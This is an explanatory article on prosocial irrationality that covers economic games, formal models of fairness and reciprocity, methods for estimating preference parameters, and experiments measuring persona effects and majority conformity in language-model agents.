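# Prosocial irrationality in language-model agents and cooperation in agent populations

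## What does it mean to act prosocially and irrationally?

Prosocial behaviour benefits others, as when someone shares money, returns a favour or pays into a common fund. Economists and psychologists have studied it for decades with simple games played for real money, in which a player can help someone else only by giving something up. Many people help even strangers they will never meet. "Prosocial irrationality" means behaviour like this, which helps others but leaves the person who does it with less than they could have had. The term covers two kinds of behaviour that need separate treatment. Some people give because they care how others fare, which need not be a mistake. Others give because they have misread the rules or because everyone around them is giving, and they would stop if they saw their error.

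Researchers now run the same games with agents built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. To turn the model into an agent, a developer describes a situation and the available actions, passes this text (the prompt) to the model, and treats the reply as the agent's choice. If the game has several rounds, software adds the result of each round to the prompt and runs the model again.

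Unlike a human subject, a language-model agent usually runs under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the rest of the text and may set a goal or a persona (a character for the model to play). Changing one word of the persona can greatly change the agent's behavior. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, 100 units of money to share with an anonymous recipient. On average, the model gave away 46.4% with no persona, 49.1% under a generous persona and 22.1% under a selfish one.

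These are averages because a language model normally picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a gift of 50 on one run and 30 on the next. Researchers therefore run the prompt many times, which they call repeated sampling, and report the spread of the answers. When they write that a model "gives 46%", they mean that its average gift was 46% under one particular wording of the prompt.

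### Five games and what people do in them

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without talking. A player's payoff is the money or points they receive from the game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below to test language-model agents. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the player who chooses the row.

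| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns one more point in either case, so two players who care only about their own points will both defect and get 1 each, even though they would get 2 each if both cooperated. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 point and gives the other player 2 more. A social dilemma is any game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

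Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both players defect, one who switches alone drops from 1 point to 0. If both cooperate, one who switches alone rises from 2 points to 3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium may be a poor outcome for every player. This analysis assumes that the game is played once. If the players meet repeatedly and do not know which round is the last, cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

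The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version used in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022), each of four players holds 20 units and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 on it while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Each player ends with 32 units if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 units and the others with 24 each.

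A self-interested player is therefore predicted to contribute nothing. The prediction is the same when the game is repeated for a fixed and known number of rounds, because nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, so nobody has a reason to build goodwill in the round before it, and so on back to the start. However, according to the survey of earlier work in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, people begin well above zero and give less as the rounds go by, and their contributions fall almost to zero when they know when the game will end.

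In the dictator game, which is simpler still, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. A purely self-interested player would give nothing. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled earlier experiments and found an average gift of about 28%, so the Llama model with no persona gave considerably more than people typically do. However, the human figure depends on which options players have. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reexamined Engel's meta-study and found that people give less when the rules also allow them to take money from the recipient.

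In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and a responder either accepts it or refuses, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this should offer the smallest amount possible. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that every possible split can be a Nash equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium alone does not predict the smallest offer. For example, if the responder plans to refuse anything under half, the proposer does best to offer half. Game theorists rule out such cases by requiring that any threat be in the interest of the player who makes it to carry out.

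Real responders in the ultimatum game do refuse low offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results and found a mean offer of 40.4% and a refusal rate of 16.2%. Güth and Kocher report that acceptance falls towards zero once offers drop below about 20%. Offers vary considerably between groups. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite one group in Peru that offered 26% and one in Japan that offered 51%. The procedure also affects how players split the money. When Güth and Tietz made players bid at auction for the two roles, hardly anyone split it equally, and responders got about a third. A researcher testing whether a language model bargains "like a human" therefore has to specify which humans to compare it with and which rules they played under.

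In the trust game, the first player may send any part of a sum to the second, the experimenter multiplies that amount (usually by three), and the second player returns as much or as little as he or she likes. A self-interested second player returns nothing, so a first player who foresees this sends nothing. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe ran the original experiment in 1995 as a single, completely anonymous round, so no one could build a reputation (EconPort, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*). Even so, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, on average $5.16 out of $10 (Futility Closet, *The Trust Game*, 2021). *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports that senders lost money on average in this experiment and in many later ones.

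### Three meanings of "irrational"

On the narrowest definition, players are irrational whenever they fail to maximise their own payoff. This makes everyone who cooperates in the one-round prisoner's dilemma irrational, along with everyone who refuses a positive offer in the ultimatum game. The refusals are more striking because they cost the responder money and also destroy the proposer's share, so even a wish to increase the total payoff cannot explain them. Güth and Kocher conclude that the ultimatum results contradict the assumption that people always maximise their own payoff, but may be consistent with rationality in a broader sense.

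The broader sense rests on the difference between payoff and utility. Utility is whatever a player acts to maximise, and it may include what other players receive. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player might value each point the other receives as much as one of her own. If the other cooperates, cooperating yields a total of 4 points and defecting yields 3. If the other defects, the totals are 3 and 2. Cooperating is therefore better for her in both cases. She understands the rules, has no false beliefs about her partner, and chooses the action that best serves what she wants. Economists have several formal models of how people value others' payoffs, but this case is enough to show that a generous agent can be fully rational.

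In a second sense, preferences are irrational if they contradict one another, whether they are selfish, generous or spiteful. Andreoni and Miller (2002) devised a test for such contradictions in *Giving According to GARP*. They gave 176 economics students a series of dictator games that varied how much a token was worth to the student and to the recipient. In one game, the student divided 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if passed on. In another, each token was worth 2 points if kept and 1 point if passed on.

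Suppose that somebody keeps 50 tokens when he gives up few points for each point the other person receives, which leaves 50 points for himself and 20 for the other. When he gives up many points for each point the other receives, he keeps only 10 tokens, which leaves 20 points for himself and 50 for the other. Each time, he could have had the outcome he chose on the other occasion, with points to spare, but turned it down. No stable ranking of outcomes, generous or otherwise, fits both choices. GARP, the "generalized axiom of revealed preference" of the title, forbids such contradictions, including those that appear only across a longer chain of choices.

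Only 18 of the 176 students broke any of the consistency rules, and all but three of their lapses were slight enough to ignore. The least consistent student, subject 40, made choices that no well-behaved preference could have produced. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated students who chose at random over eight such budgets broke the rules. Only about a quarter of the real students purely maximised their own money. Twenty-five always equalised the two payoffs, and eleven gave the tokens to whichever person would get more points for them, as the player in the example above would. Most of the students were therefore irrational by the own-payoff standard, but almost none were by the standard of consistency. This is a strong reason not to use "irrational" to mean "generous", although these were economics students in a setting without an opponent, and the result may not carry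 over to bargaining.

The last meaning concerns beliefs. A player may have selfish and consistent preferences and still act on a belief that the evidence does not support. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a player who thinks her contribution can influence what the others contribute in the same round, even though everyone decides at once. She contributes to make money, but her groupmates still benefit.

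Conformity can produce the same effect. Imagine a public goods player who wants only to earn as much as possible, and whose three groupmates all say that contributing everything is the way to do it. He could work out from the rules that they are wrong, but he goes along with the majority and contributes his 20 units. He ends up 12 units poorer than if he had kept them, and each of the others ends up 8 units richer. Anyone who saw only the contribution would think he was generous, but he helped the others by mistake and would have kept his money if they had told him to. The CogMir experiments test language models for this sort of herd behaviour. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2018) made use of such errors in human players in *Exploiting a cognitive bias promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*.

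Researchers disagree about how much human giving comes from error, and the dispute centres on why contributions decline in public goods games. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, argue that the average keeps falling because many people will contribute if others do, but prefer to contribute a little less than the others. Burton-Chellew and Guérin argue instead that confused players are gradually learning that contributing loses money. They showed some groups only what their groupmates had contributed and other groups only their own earnings. Contributions fell faster, by 1.7 percentage points per round, among players who saw their earnings. A player who fully understood the game and cared about matching the others should have had no use for seeing their own earnings.

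But Wang, Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that only 2.5% to 4% of players misunderstood the game after a strict quiz on the rules. Strømland and colleagues replied that in one of the two experiments, 74% of the players who had passed the quiz got a closely related question wrong. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that the experiments had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so the effect of the strict quiz is unknown. The replies seem right that some players remain confused after careful instruction, but they do not establish that confusion explains most of the giving. The human benchmark for this game probably reflects both concern for others and error, in unknown proportions.

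### Why designers and forecasters need the distinction

Two agents with identical records of cooperation can behave differently when conditions change. An agent that cares about others' payoffs adjusts its help according to how much the recipient gains relative to what it gives up. Andreoni and Miller's students, with 40 tokens to divide, passed on about 15 when each was worth four times as much to the recipient as to themselves, and about 3 when the values were reversed. This behaviour was orderly enough to predict, and the utility functions that Andreoni and Miller estimated from their data successfully characterised the results of other studies. An agent that helps by mistake, however, may stop if it is shown the correct arithmetic, or if its model is replaced with one that does the arithmetic unprompted, even when the payoffs stay the same.

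*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists understanding other agents' beliefs, incentives and capabilities among the abilities that cooperation requires. One example is a self-driving car near a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone. The pedestrian surely wants to avoid a collision, but if the pedestrian had not noticed the car, a prediction based on this goal alone would be wrong.

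If an agent withholds help because it has misunderstood the situation, its designer may only need to give it clearer instructions, but an agent that understands the situation and gives no weight to others needs different goals or different payoffs. To tell error from concern, Burton-Chellew and Guérin had each participant play one round before the main game and one after it with computerised groupmates that chose at random and earned nothing. Contributions in those rounds cannot come from concern for the group, because nobody else in the group could benefit.

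The same check can be run on a language-model agent if the prompt is otherwise held fixed. Andreoni and Miller allowed that a person's preferences might shift with the framing of a decision, and the persona results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the shift can be very large for a language model. An agent might pass every consistency test under two different system prompts while showing quite different preferences under each.

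## Which models describe fairness, reciprocity and concern for others?

Economists describe social preferences with formulas that turn the payoffs of a game into the utility a player tries to maximise. Each formula contains one or more numbers, such as the weight a player puts on other people's money. Once a researcher has measured those numbers in one game, the formula can be used to predict what the player will do in others. The main formulas give the same predictions for many simple choices. They differ most in how they predict a player will treat someone who does not cooperate, and in a group that treatment can affect whether cooperation lasts.

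### A weight on the group's total

The simplest formula adds a share of the group's total payoff to the player's own:

V = u + λW

Here u is the player's own payoff, W is the sum of everyone's payoffs, and λ (lambda) is the prosociality weight, which is zero for a self-interested player. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use this formula to measure how much concern for others a game requires, which they define as the smallest λ at which some outcome with the highest possible total payoff is also a Nash equilibrium. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, apply the formula to language-model agents and give every agent in a game the same λ.

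In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The player's utility is then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 + 4λ | 3λ |
| **Defect** | 3 + 3λ | 1 + 2λ |

In both columns, cooperating is better than defecting by λ − 1. Whatever the other player does, she should cooperate if λ is above 1 and defect if it is below 1. The threshold is 1 because cooperating lowers her own payoff by 1 point and raises the total by 1 point.

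When λ is 1, her own points count twice and the other player's count once, because W includes her own payoff. She approaches equal weighting only as λ grows without limit. Some researchers write the formula as a weighted average of a player's own payoff and everyone else's, and on that scale the threshold in this game is 1/3. Apt and Schäfer prove that several such versions are equivalent, so a weight of 1/3 in one study may describe the same agent as a weight of 1 in another.

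The public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6 also has a threshold of 1, because each unit costs the contributor 0.6 and raises the total by 0.6. If 16 players share the pot instead, each unit returns only 0.1 to its contributor, and the threshold rises to 1.5. A larger group can also lower the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma where each cooperator pays 1 point to give 2 points to every other player, it falls from 1 with two players to 0.2 with four, because the same sacrifice now helps three players instead of one.

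In some games no finite λ is enough to bring the players to the best outcome for the group. One is the tragedy of the commons, in which each player chooses how much to take from a shared resource. At the level of use that is best for the group, the total payoff is at its peak, so a player who takes very slightly more gains something while the total hardly falls. A higher λ brings the players closer to that level, but some small amount of overuse is still worthwhile to each player, however large λ is.

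### Dislike of unequal payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume instead that some people dislike unequal payoffs, especially when they are the ones with less. If x is a player's own payoff and y is the other's, their formula for two players is:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The term max(y − x, 0) is the amount by which the player is behind, or zero if she is not behind. The weight on being behind is α, and the weight on being ahead is β. In larger groups, the player compares herself with every other player and averages the gaps.

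Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. A player with a β of 0.5 who is ahead does not mind whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. With a β of 1, she would throw a dollar away to reduce her lead, which they consider implausible. They put no upper limit on α. A player with an α of 4 would pay a dollar to destroy $1.25 belonging to someone richer.

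This formula can explain why people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, which a positive λ cannot. Suppose the proposer offers a share s of less than half. Accepting leaves the responder behind by 1 − 2s, so it is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to him, and refusing is worth nothing. He therefore refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a fifth of the money if α is 1/3, and a third if α is 1.

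The prisoner's dilemma looks like this to an inequity-averse player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −3α |
| **Defect** | 3 − 3β | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, she does better by cooperating whenever her β is above 1/3. If the other player defects, she does better by defecting whatever her α and β are, because defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth at most 0. When both players have a β above 1/3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria.

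### Why the difference matters for groups

A player with a λ above 1 can cooperate without knowing what her partner will do, but an inequity-averse player has to be fairly confident that her partner will cooperate. Suppose her α is 1, her β is 0.6, and she believes her partner will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) to her and defecting is worth 1.2p + (1 − p), so she does better by cooperating only if p is above 5/6. Two such players may both defect even though they both prefer mutual cooperation, because neither trusts the other enough.

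If the partner is certain to defect, the player with the high λ still cooperates, so she gets nothing and the partner gets 3. The inequity-averse player defects, so both get 1. Defecting protects her but lowers the total from 3 points to 2.

One selfish member can reduce cooperation more in a larger group. In the four-player public goods game, an inequity-averse player will match the others' contributions only if her β is above 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt's results imply that if even one of the four has a lower β, nobody contributes in the only equilibrium. Players with a λ above 1 would contribute everything, no matter how many of the others gave nothing.

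To predict how often real groups fail to cooperate, Fehr and Schmidt chose a spread of α and β that fits behaviour in the ultimatum game. They assumed that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or 0. In a typical four-player public goods game, where each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every player, contributions can last only if all four players have a β above 0.5. Only 2.6% of random groups meet that condition, so contributions should almost always collapse. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of 1,042 people contributed nothing in the final round. The prediction is roughly right, but it doesn't explain the other 27%. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's confused players would also produce a similar decline.

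The prediction changes if players can pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing who contributed. Selfish players would never pay for this. But a player with a high α hates earning less than a free-rider, and punishing the free-rider narrows the gap. One such player can be enough to make full contribution an equilibrium, if she is also willing to contribute when the others do and punishment is cheap enough. In a group of four, if her α is 4, taking away a dollar must cost her less than about 27 cents. Her strong dislike of being behind therefore sustains cooperation here, although it makes her give up on cooperation in the ordinary game. Fehr and Schmidt cite a 1996 experiment in which roughly 80% of people contributed everything in the final round when punishment was possible.

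Competition can make fair-minded people look selfish. In an experiment that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers competed to make an offer to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting practically everything. A proposer who dislikes inequality cannot prevent it here, because someone else will win with a higher offer, so he may as well try to win himself. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the outcome is the same however much the players dislike being behind (α) or ahead (β). An experimenter therefore cannot infer the players' preferences from selfish behaviour in a market like this.

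### Concern for the total and for the worse off

Many people who are behind will give up money to help somebody who is already ahead, which an inequity-averse person should never do. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, tested this in 29 short games with 467 participants. In one game, player B chose between 400 for each player and 750 for A with 375 for B. About half of the B players gave up 25 so that A could gain 350, even though this put them behind.

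In another game, B could accept 200 while A got 800, or leave both with nothing. A had made no decision for B to punish. The distribution of α that Fehr and Schmidt assumed predicts that 70% of people would destroy the money, but none of the 36 B players did. This suggests that people who refuse such a split in the ultimatum game are reacting more to the proposer's greed than to the inequality. However, Charness and Rabin call the evidence limited because refusals were not very common even when B had a reason to retaliate.

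Their own formula lets the weight on the other player's payoff depend on who has more:

U = (1 − ρ)x + ρy when the player is ahead

U = (1 − σ)x + σy when the player is behind

The weights are ρ (rho) and σ (sigma). If the other player has behaved selfishly, both weights fall by θ (theta). Inequity aversion is the special case where ρ equals β and σ equals −α, so the player wants those ahead of her to have less. If ρ and σ are equal and positive, the player acts as if she had a fixed λ. Charness and Rabin argue that most people lie between these cases, with a large ρ and a smaller, non-negative σ. Such people want everyone to have more, but care most about whoever has least.

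In the prisoner's dilemma, this player cooperates with a cooperator if ρ is above 1/3 and with a defector if σ is above 1/3. Fitting the formula to their data, Charness and Rabin estimated ρ at about 0.42 and σ at about zero. The average participant should therefore cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, as an inequity-averse person would, but without minding that someone else has more.

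### Kind and unkind intentions

Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on the final payoffs, so it treats a partner who chose to help in the same way as one who had no choice. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, developed a model in which people help those who mean to be kind and hurt those who mean to be unkind. The player maximises:

U = x + k · (1 + f)

Here x is again her own payoff, f is her kindness to the other player, and k is how kind she believes the other player is being to her. If k is negative, she gains by making f negative too.

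Rabin calculates a player's kindness, f, from the payoffs she could give the other player, given what she expects the other to do. He takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest of these payoffs, leaving out any outcome that she could change to make one of them better off without hurting the other. Her kindness is the payoff she gives minus this midpoint, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest of all the payoffs she could give.

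Suppose that each point in the prisoner's dilemma is worth X in money and that both players expect cooperation. By cooperating, a player gives the other 2X when she could have given 0. The midpoint is X, so her kindness is (2X − X)/2X, or 1/2. If she defects, it is −1/2. Since she believes that her partner is also being kind, k is 1/2. Cooperating is worth 2X + 0.75 to her and defecting is worth 3X + 0.25, so she cooperates if X is below 1/2. If both players expect defection, each sees the other as unkind and defects at any stakes. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria at low stakes, as with inequity aversion, but only mutual defection is an equilibrium at high stakes. Rabin did not tie his units to real money, so the threshold of 1/2 cannot be converted into dollars.

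Rabin also considers a game in which one player can only cooperate. In his model, the other player always defects, because she owes no gratitude to somebody who had no alternative. An inequity-averse player with a β above 1/3 would still cooperate. Experimenters can therefore test for the effect of intentions by taking away one player's choice and seeing whether the other behaves differently. Charness and Rabin made comparisons of this kind and found that people were not much more generous to those who had been kind to them, but became less generous to those who had been selfish.

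Returning a favour in a repeated game may be only a way to earn more later. *Why social preferences matter* uses the word "reciprocity" only for responses to friendly or hostile acts that people make even when they can expect no material gain. Tests of reciprocity as a preference therefore use single-round games. Rabin's model is hard to apply beyond such games. It covers only two players and depends on each player's beliefs about what the other expects her to do. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their formula partly because of this difficulty.

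### Acting as if others did the same

A person may also cooperate because she asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, model a player who puts some weight on this question and the rest on her own payoff:

U = (1 − κ) · π(a, b) + κ · π(a, a)

The first term contains her actual payoff when she does a and her partner does b. The second contains the payoff she would get if her partner also did a. The weight κ (kappa) is her degree of morality. In the prisoner's dilemma, if her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3 − 2κ. If her partner defects, cooperating is worth 2κ and defecting is worth 1. She cooperates in both cases if κ is above 1/2.

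This player acts like someone with a λ above 1, but she gives no weight to her partner's payoff, and in other games this can hurt them both. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If her partner is certain to choose B, a player with any positive λ also chooses B. A player with a κ above 1/2 chooses A, because A would be best if both chose it, and both players get nothing.

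Alger and Weibull find that when people cannot see each other's preferences, the evolutionarily stable κ equals the "index of assortativity", which measures how much more likely people are to meet their own type than chance would imply. If people meet at random, the index is zero and selfishness is stable. A population of copies of one language model is at the other extreme, since every agent meets its own type, but it has no rival type for selection to favour.

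The table gives the conditions under which each kind of player cooperates in the one-round prisoner's dilemma.

| What the player cares about | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
|---|---|---|
| The group's total | λ > 1 | λ > 1 |
| Equal payoffs | β > 1/3 | never |
| The total, and whoever has least | ρ > 1/3 | σ > 1/3 |
| The other's intentions | stakes are low | never, if each expects defection |
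| What if everyone did this? | κ > 1/2 | κ > 1/2 |

Many of these players make identical choices in this game. If an agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, a researcher cannot tell from this game whether the agent dislikes inequality, responds to intentions or cares little about people who have more than it does.

### What psychologists add

Psychologists treat concern for others as a fairly stable trait, which they call social value orientation. They now usually measure it with a set of sliders that Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf published in 2011 in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. Each slider offers a range of ways to divide money between the person choosing and someone else. One runs from 100 for herself and 50 for the other person to 85 for each. The researcher averages the amounts she gives herself and the other person across six sliders and converts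 the two averages into an angle. Someone who cares only about her own payoff has an angle near zero, and someone who weighs both people equally has an angle of about 45 degrees. Competitive people, who give up money to stay ahead, have negative angles.

The scale sorts people into types and counts those above about 22 degrees as prosocial, but a prosocial person may still defect. Suppose someone values another person's points at 0.45 of her own. On the slider above, she would give up 15 points so that the other could gain 35, and her overall score would class her as prosocial. In the prisoner's dilemma, she would have to give up 1 point for the other to gain 2, which is worthwhile only if she values the other's points at more than 0.5 of her own. The six sliders also do not separate people who want equal payoffs from people who want a high total, so Murphy and colleagues added nine more for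 that purpose. Balliet, Parks and Joireman combined 82 studies in 2009 and found a correlation of about 0.3 between social value orientation and cooperation in social dilemmas, so the trait helps predict cooperation but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. In the classic test, a child watches a character put an object in one place and leave the room, then sees someone else move it. To predict where the character will look for the object, the child has to keep track of the character's belief, which is now false. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum modelled this kind of reasoning mathematically in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). In their model, an observer assumes that people usually choose actions that serve their goals, and works backwards from the actions to the goals.

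Suppose a player thinks her partner is equally likely to be selfish or prosocial, and that selfish people cooperate 10% of the time and prosocial people 90%. If she sees him cooperate once, the probability that he is prosocial rises from 50% to 90%, so the chance that he cooperates next time is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The inequity-averse player described earlier needed about 83%, so she would want a little more evidence before cooperating. Theory of mind can help cooperation in this way, but it is not itself concern for others, because a selfish player can use the same reasoning to find people who will cooperate with him while he defects.

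The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues proposed that people cooperate partly out of habit. According to their social heuristics hypothesis, people learn in daily life that cooperation usually benefits them, because they meet the same people again and have reputations to protect. They then bring the habit into a one-round game with strangers, where it does not benefit them, so their generosity there is closer to a mistake than to a social preference. If they stop to think, some of them notice this and become more selfish.

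In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), Rand, Greene and Nowak asked some people to decide within ten seconds how much to contribute to a public good and made others wait. The people who decided quickly gave more. However, the experimenters excluded everyone who missed the time limit, and these people may have differed from those who met it. Twenty-one laboratories repeated the experiment in a joint 2017 report. With the same exclusions, people under time pressure gave about 10 percentage points more. But about two thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the limit, and the difference disappeared when the laboratories included everyone.

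Rand combined 67 studies that encouraged intuition in various ways, and reported in 2016 that it raised cooperation by 17% in games where cooperating could not benefit the player. In 2020, Kvarven and colleagues analysed 82 experiments and found a smaller effect, which depended entirely on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion. Such instructions may lead people to think that generosity is the right answer. The evidence is now against the claim that time pressure makes people cooperate, and the remaining support for the wider hypothesis that intuition increases cooperation comes from a few experiments that are open to other explanations.

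### Estimating the numbers from choices

Neither people nor language models choose the same way every time, so researchers need formulas that allow for mistakes. The most common is the logit model, also called noisy best reply. If C is cooperating and D is defecting, the probability that a player cooperates is:

P(C) = exp(γU(C)) / [exp(γU(C)) + exp(γU(D))]

The noise parameter γ (gamma) sets how strongly utility affects the choice. If γ is zero, the player chooses at random. As γ grows, she chooses the better option more reliably. She also makes mistakes that lose little utility more often than mistakes that lose a lot. In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey extended the idea to players who take each other's mistakes into account, and called the result quantal response equilibrium.

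An agent's rate of cooperation in a single game is not enough to find its λ. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating is better than defecting by λ − 1, so the rate depends only on γ(λ − 1). An agent that cooperates 73% of the time could have a λ of 1.5 and a γ of 2, or a λ of 3 and a γ of 0.5. One that cooperates half the time could have a λ of 1 or be choosing at random.

A second game can separate λ from γ. Suppose the agent can give away 1 point and the other player receives 1 point. The total does not change, so λ has no effect and the agent should give only by mistake. If its γ is 2, it will give 12% of the time, and if its γ is 0.5, it will give 38% of the time. Once the researcher knows γ, they can calculate λ from the first game.

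With more games, researchers use a computer to find the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Charness and Rabin applied it to 903 decisions by B players and compared models by log-likelihood, where values closer to zero indicate a better fit. Random choice would score −626. Pure self-interest scored −593, a model with a single weight on the other player's payoff scored −575, and a model with a weight that applied only when B was ahead scored −528. Adding a separate weight for when B was behind improved the last score by only 0.2.

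Their γ in the last of these models was 0.014, which is small because the payoffs were in the hundreds. At that value, a player would choose the better of two options about 80% of the time if their utilities differed by 100. If every payoff were multiplied by ten, the same choices would give a γ one tenth as large, so γ is comparable only between studies that use the same payoff scale. Charness and Rabin also warn that their method assigns everyone the same preferences and treats differences between people as noise. If half the players always cooperated and half always defected, the method would describe one typical player who chooses at random. Pooling a language model's answers under a generous persona and a selfish one could lead to the same mistake.

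Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used a shortcut to estimate α and β for a language model. They had it play the ultimatum game 100 times at each setting and inferred α from the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time. This is reasonable, because in the logit model an agent accepts exactly half the time when accepting and refusing are equally good, whatever its γ. They inferred β from the average offer, which is harder to justify because a proposer may offer more out of concern for equality or out of fear of a refusal. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that even a completely selfish proposer should offer a third of the money, given the responders they assumed. A dictator game would be a better test of β because the other player cannot refuse, although Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that people will give either half or nothing,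 and many real gifts fall in between.

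## Do language models share human social biases?

Some human generosity comes from errors of judgement, and a language model trained on human writing could have learned the same errors. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors using CogMir, a software framework that repeats classic psychology experiments with language models in place of people. They concluded that models closely resemble people in the biases that help people get along, but differ from them in other biases.

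The researchers tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on seven biases. The other "people" in the experiments were text that the researchers had written in advance, and the human results came from earlier literature. A model's score on each bias is M/N, where M is the number of biased answers and N is the number of times the researchers asked. The score therefore depends on which answers the researchers counted as biased, and several of those answers are not clearly mistakes.

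### Following a majority

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious.

In CogMir's version, the prompt placed the model in a room with seven other participants who all chose answer B to a two-option question. For 100 of the questions, such as the colour of a banana, B was wrong and every model had answered correctly 50 times out of 50 when asked alone. Another 100 questions had answers that no one could know, such as the weather in Brooklyn on a certain day in 2027. The researchers asked each question ten times. They also tried versions in which one of the seven disagreed or said "do not know". The table shows how often each model chose the majority's answer.

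| Model | Known answer, all 7 wrong | Unanswerable, all 7 agree | Unanswerable, 1 disagrees | Unanswerable, 1 does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 59.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1.2% | 58.1% | 23.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 1.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-medium | 0.9% | 0% | 2.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude 2.0 | 5.1% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.3% | 0.5% | 30.5% | 30.4% |
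| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.0% | 31.2% | 92.9% | 96.6% |

The first column is the closest match to Asch's experiment, and it shows much less conformity than he found in people. Liu and colleagues report a human-like level of conformity because they average over all their conditions. Their 28% average combines about 5% on the known questions with 51% on the unanswerable ones. A model that chose randomly between A and B would score 50% on the unanswerable questions. The researchers did not report how often each model chose B on those questions when it answered alone, so it is unclear how much of the 51% is due to the majority.

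GPT-4 was clearly not choosing at random, but following the majority can be sound reasoning. Suppose seven people independently give the same answer to a question, and each is right 60% of the time. With no other evidence, the odds that their answer is right are (0.6/0.4)⁷, or about 17 to 1, a probability of about 94%. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where a person conforms because others may know something, from normative influence, where a person conforms to win approval or avoid conflict. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) notes that economists have found human conformity consistent with Bayesian updating, the rule behind the calculation above. GPT-4 gave an informational reason when it changed its forecast for a day in 2027 from rain to sun, writing that the consensus "might indicate shared knowledge or insight".

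The calculation fails if the seven people copied one another or know no more than the model does, and nobody can forecast the weather a year or more ahead. But if it fails, A and B are equally good guesses, so following the majority does not make the model less likely to be right. Whether or not the calculation holds, it is hard to call the behaviour irrational in any of the three senses from the first section.

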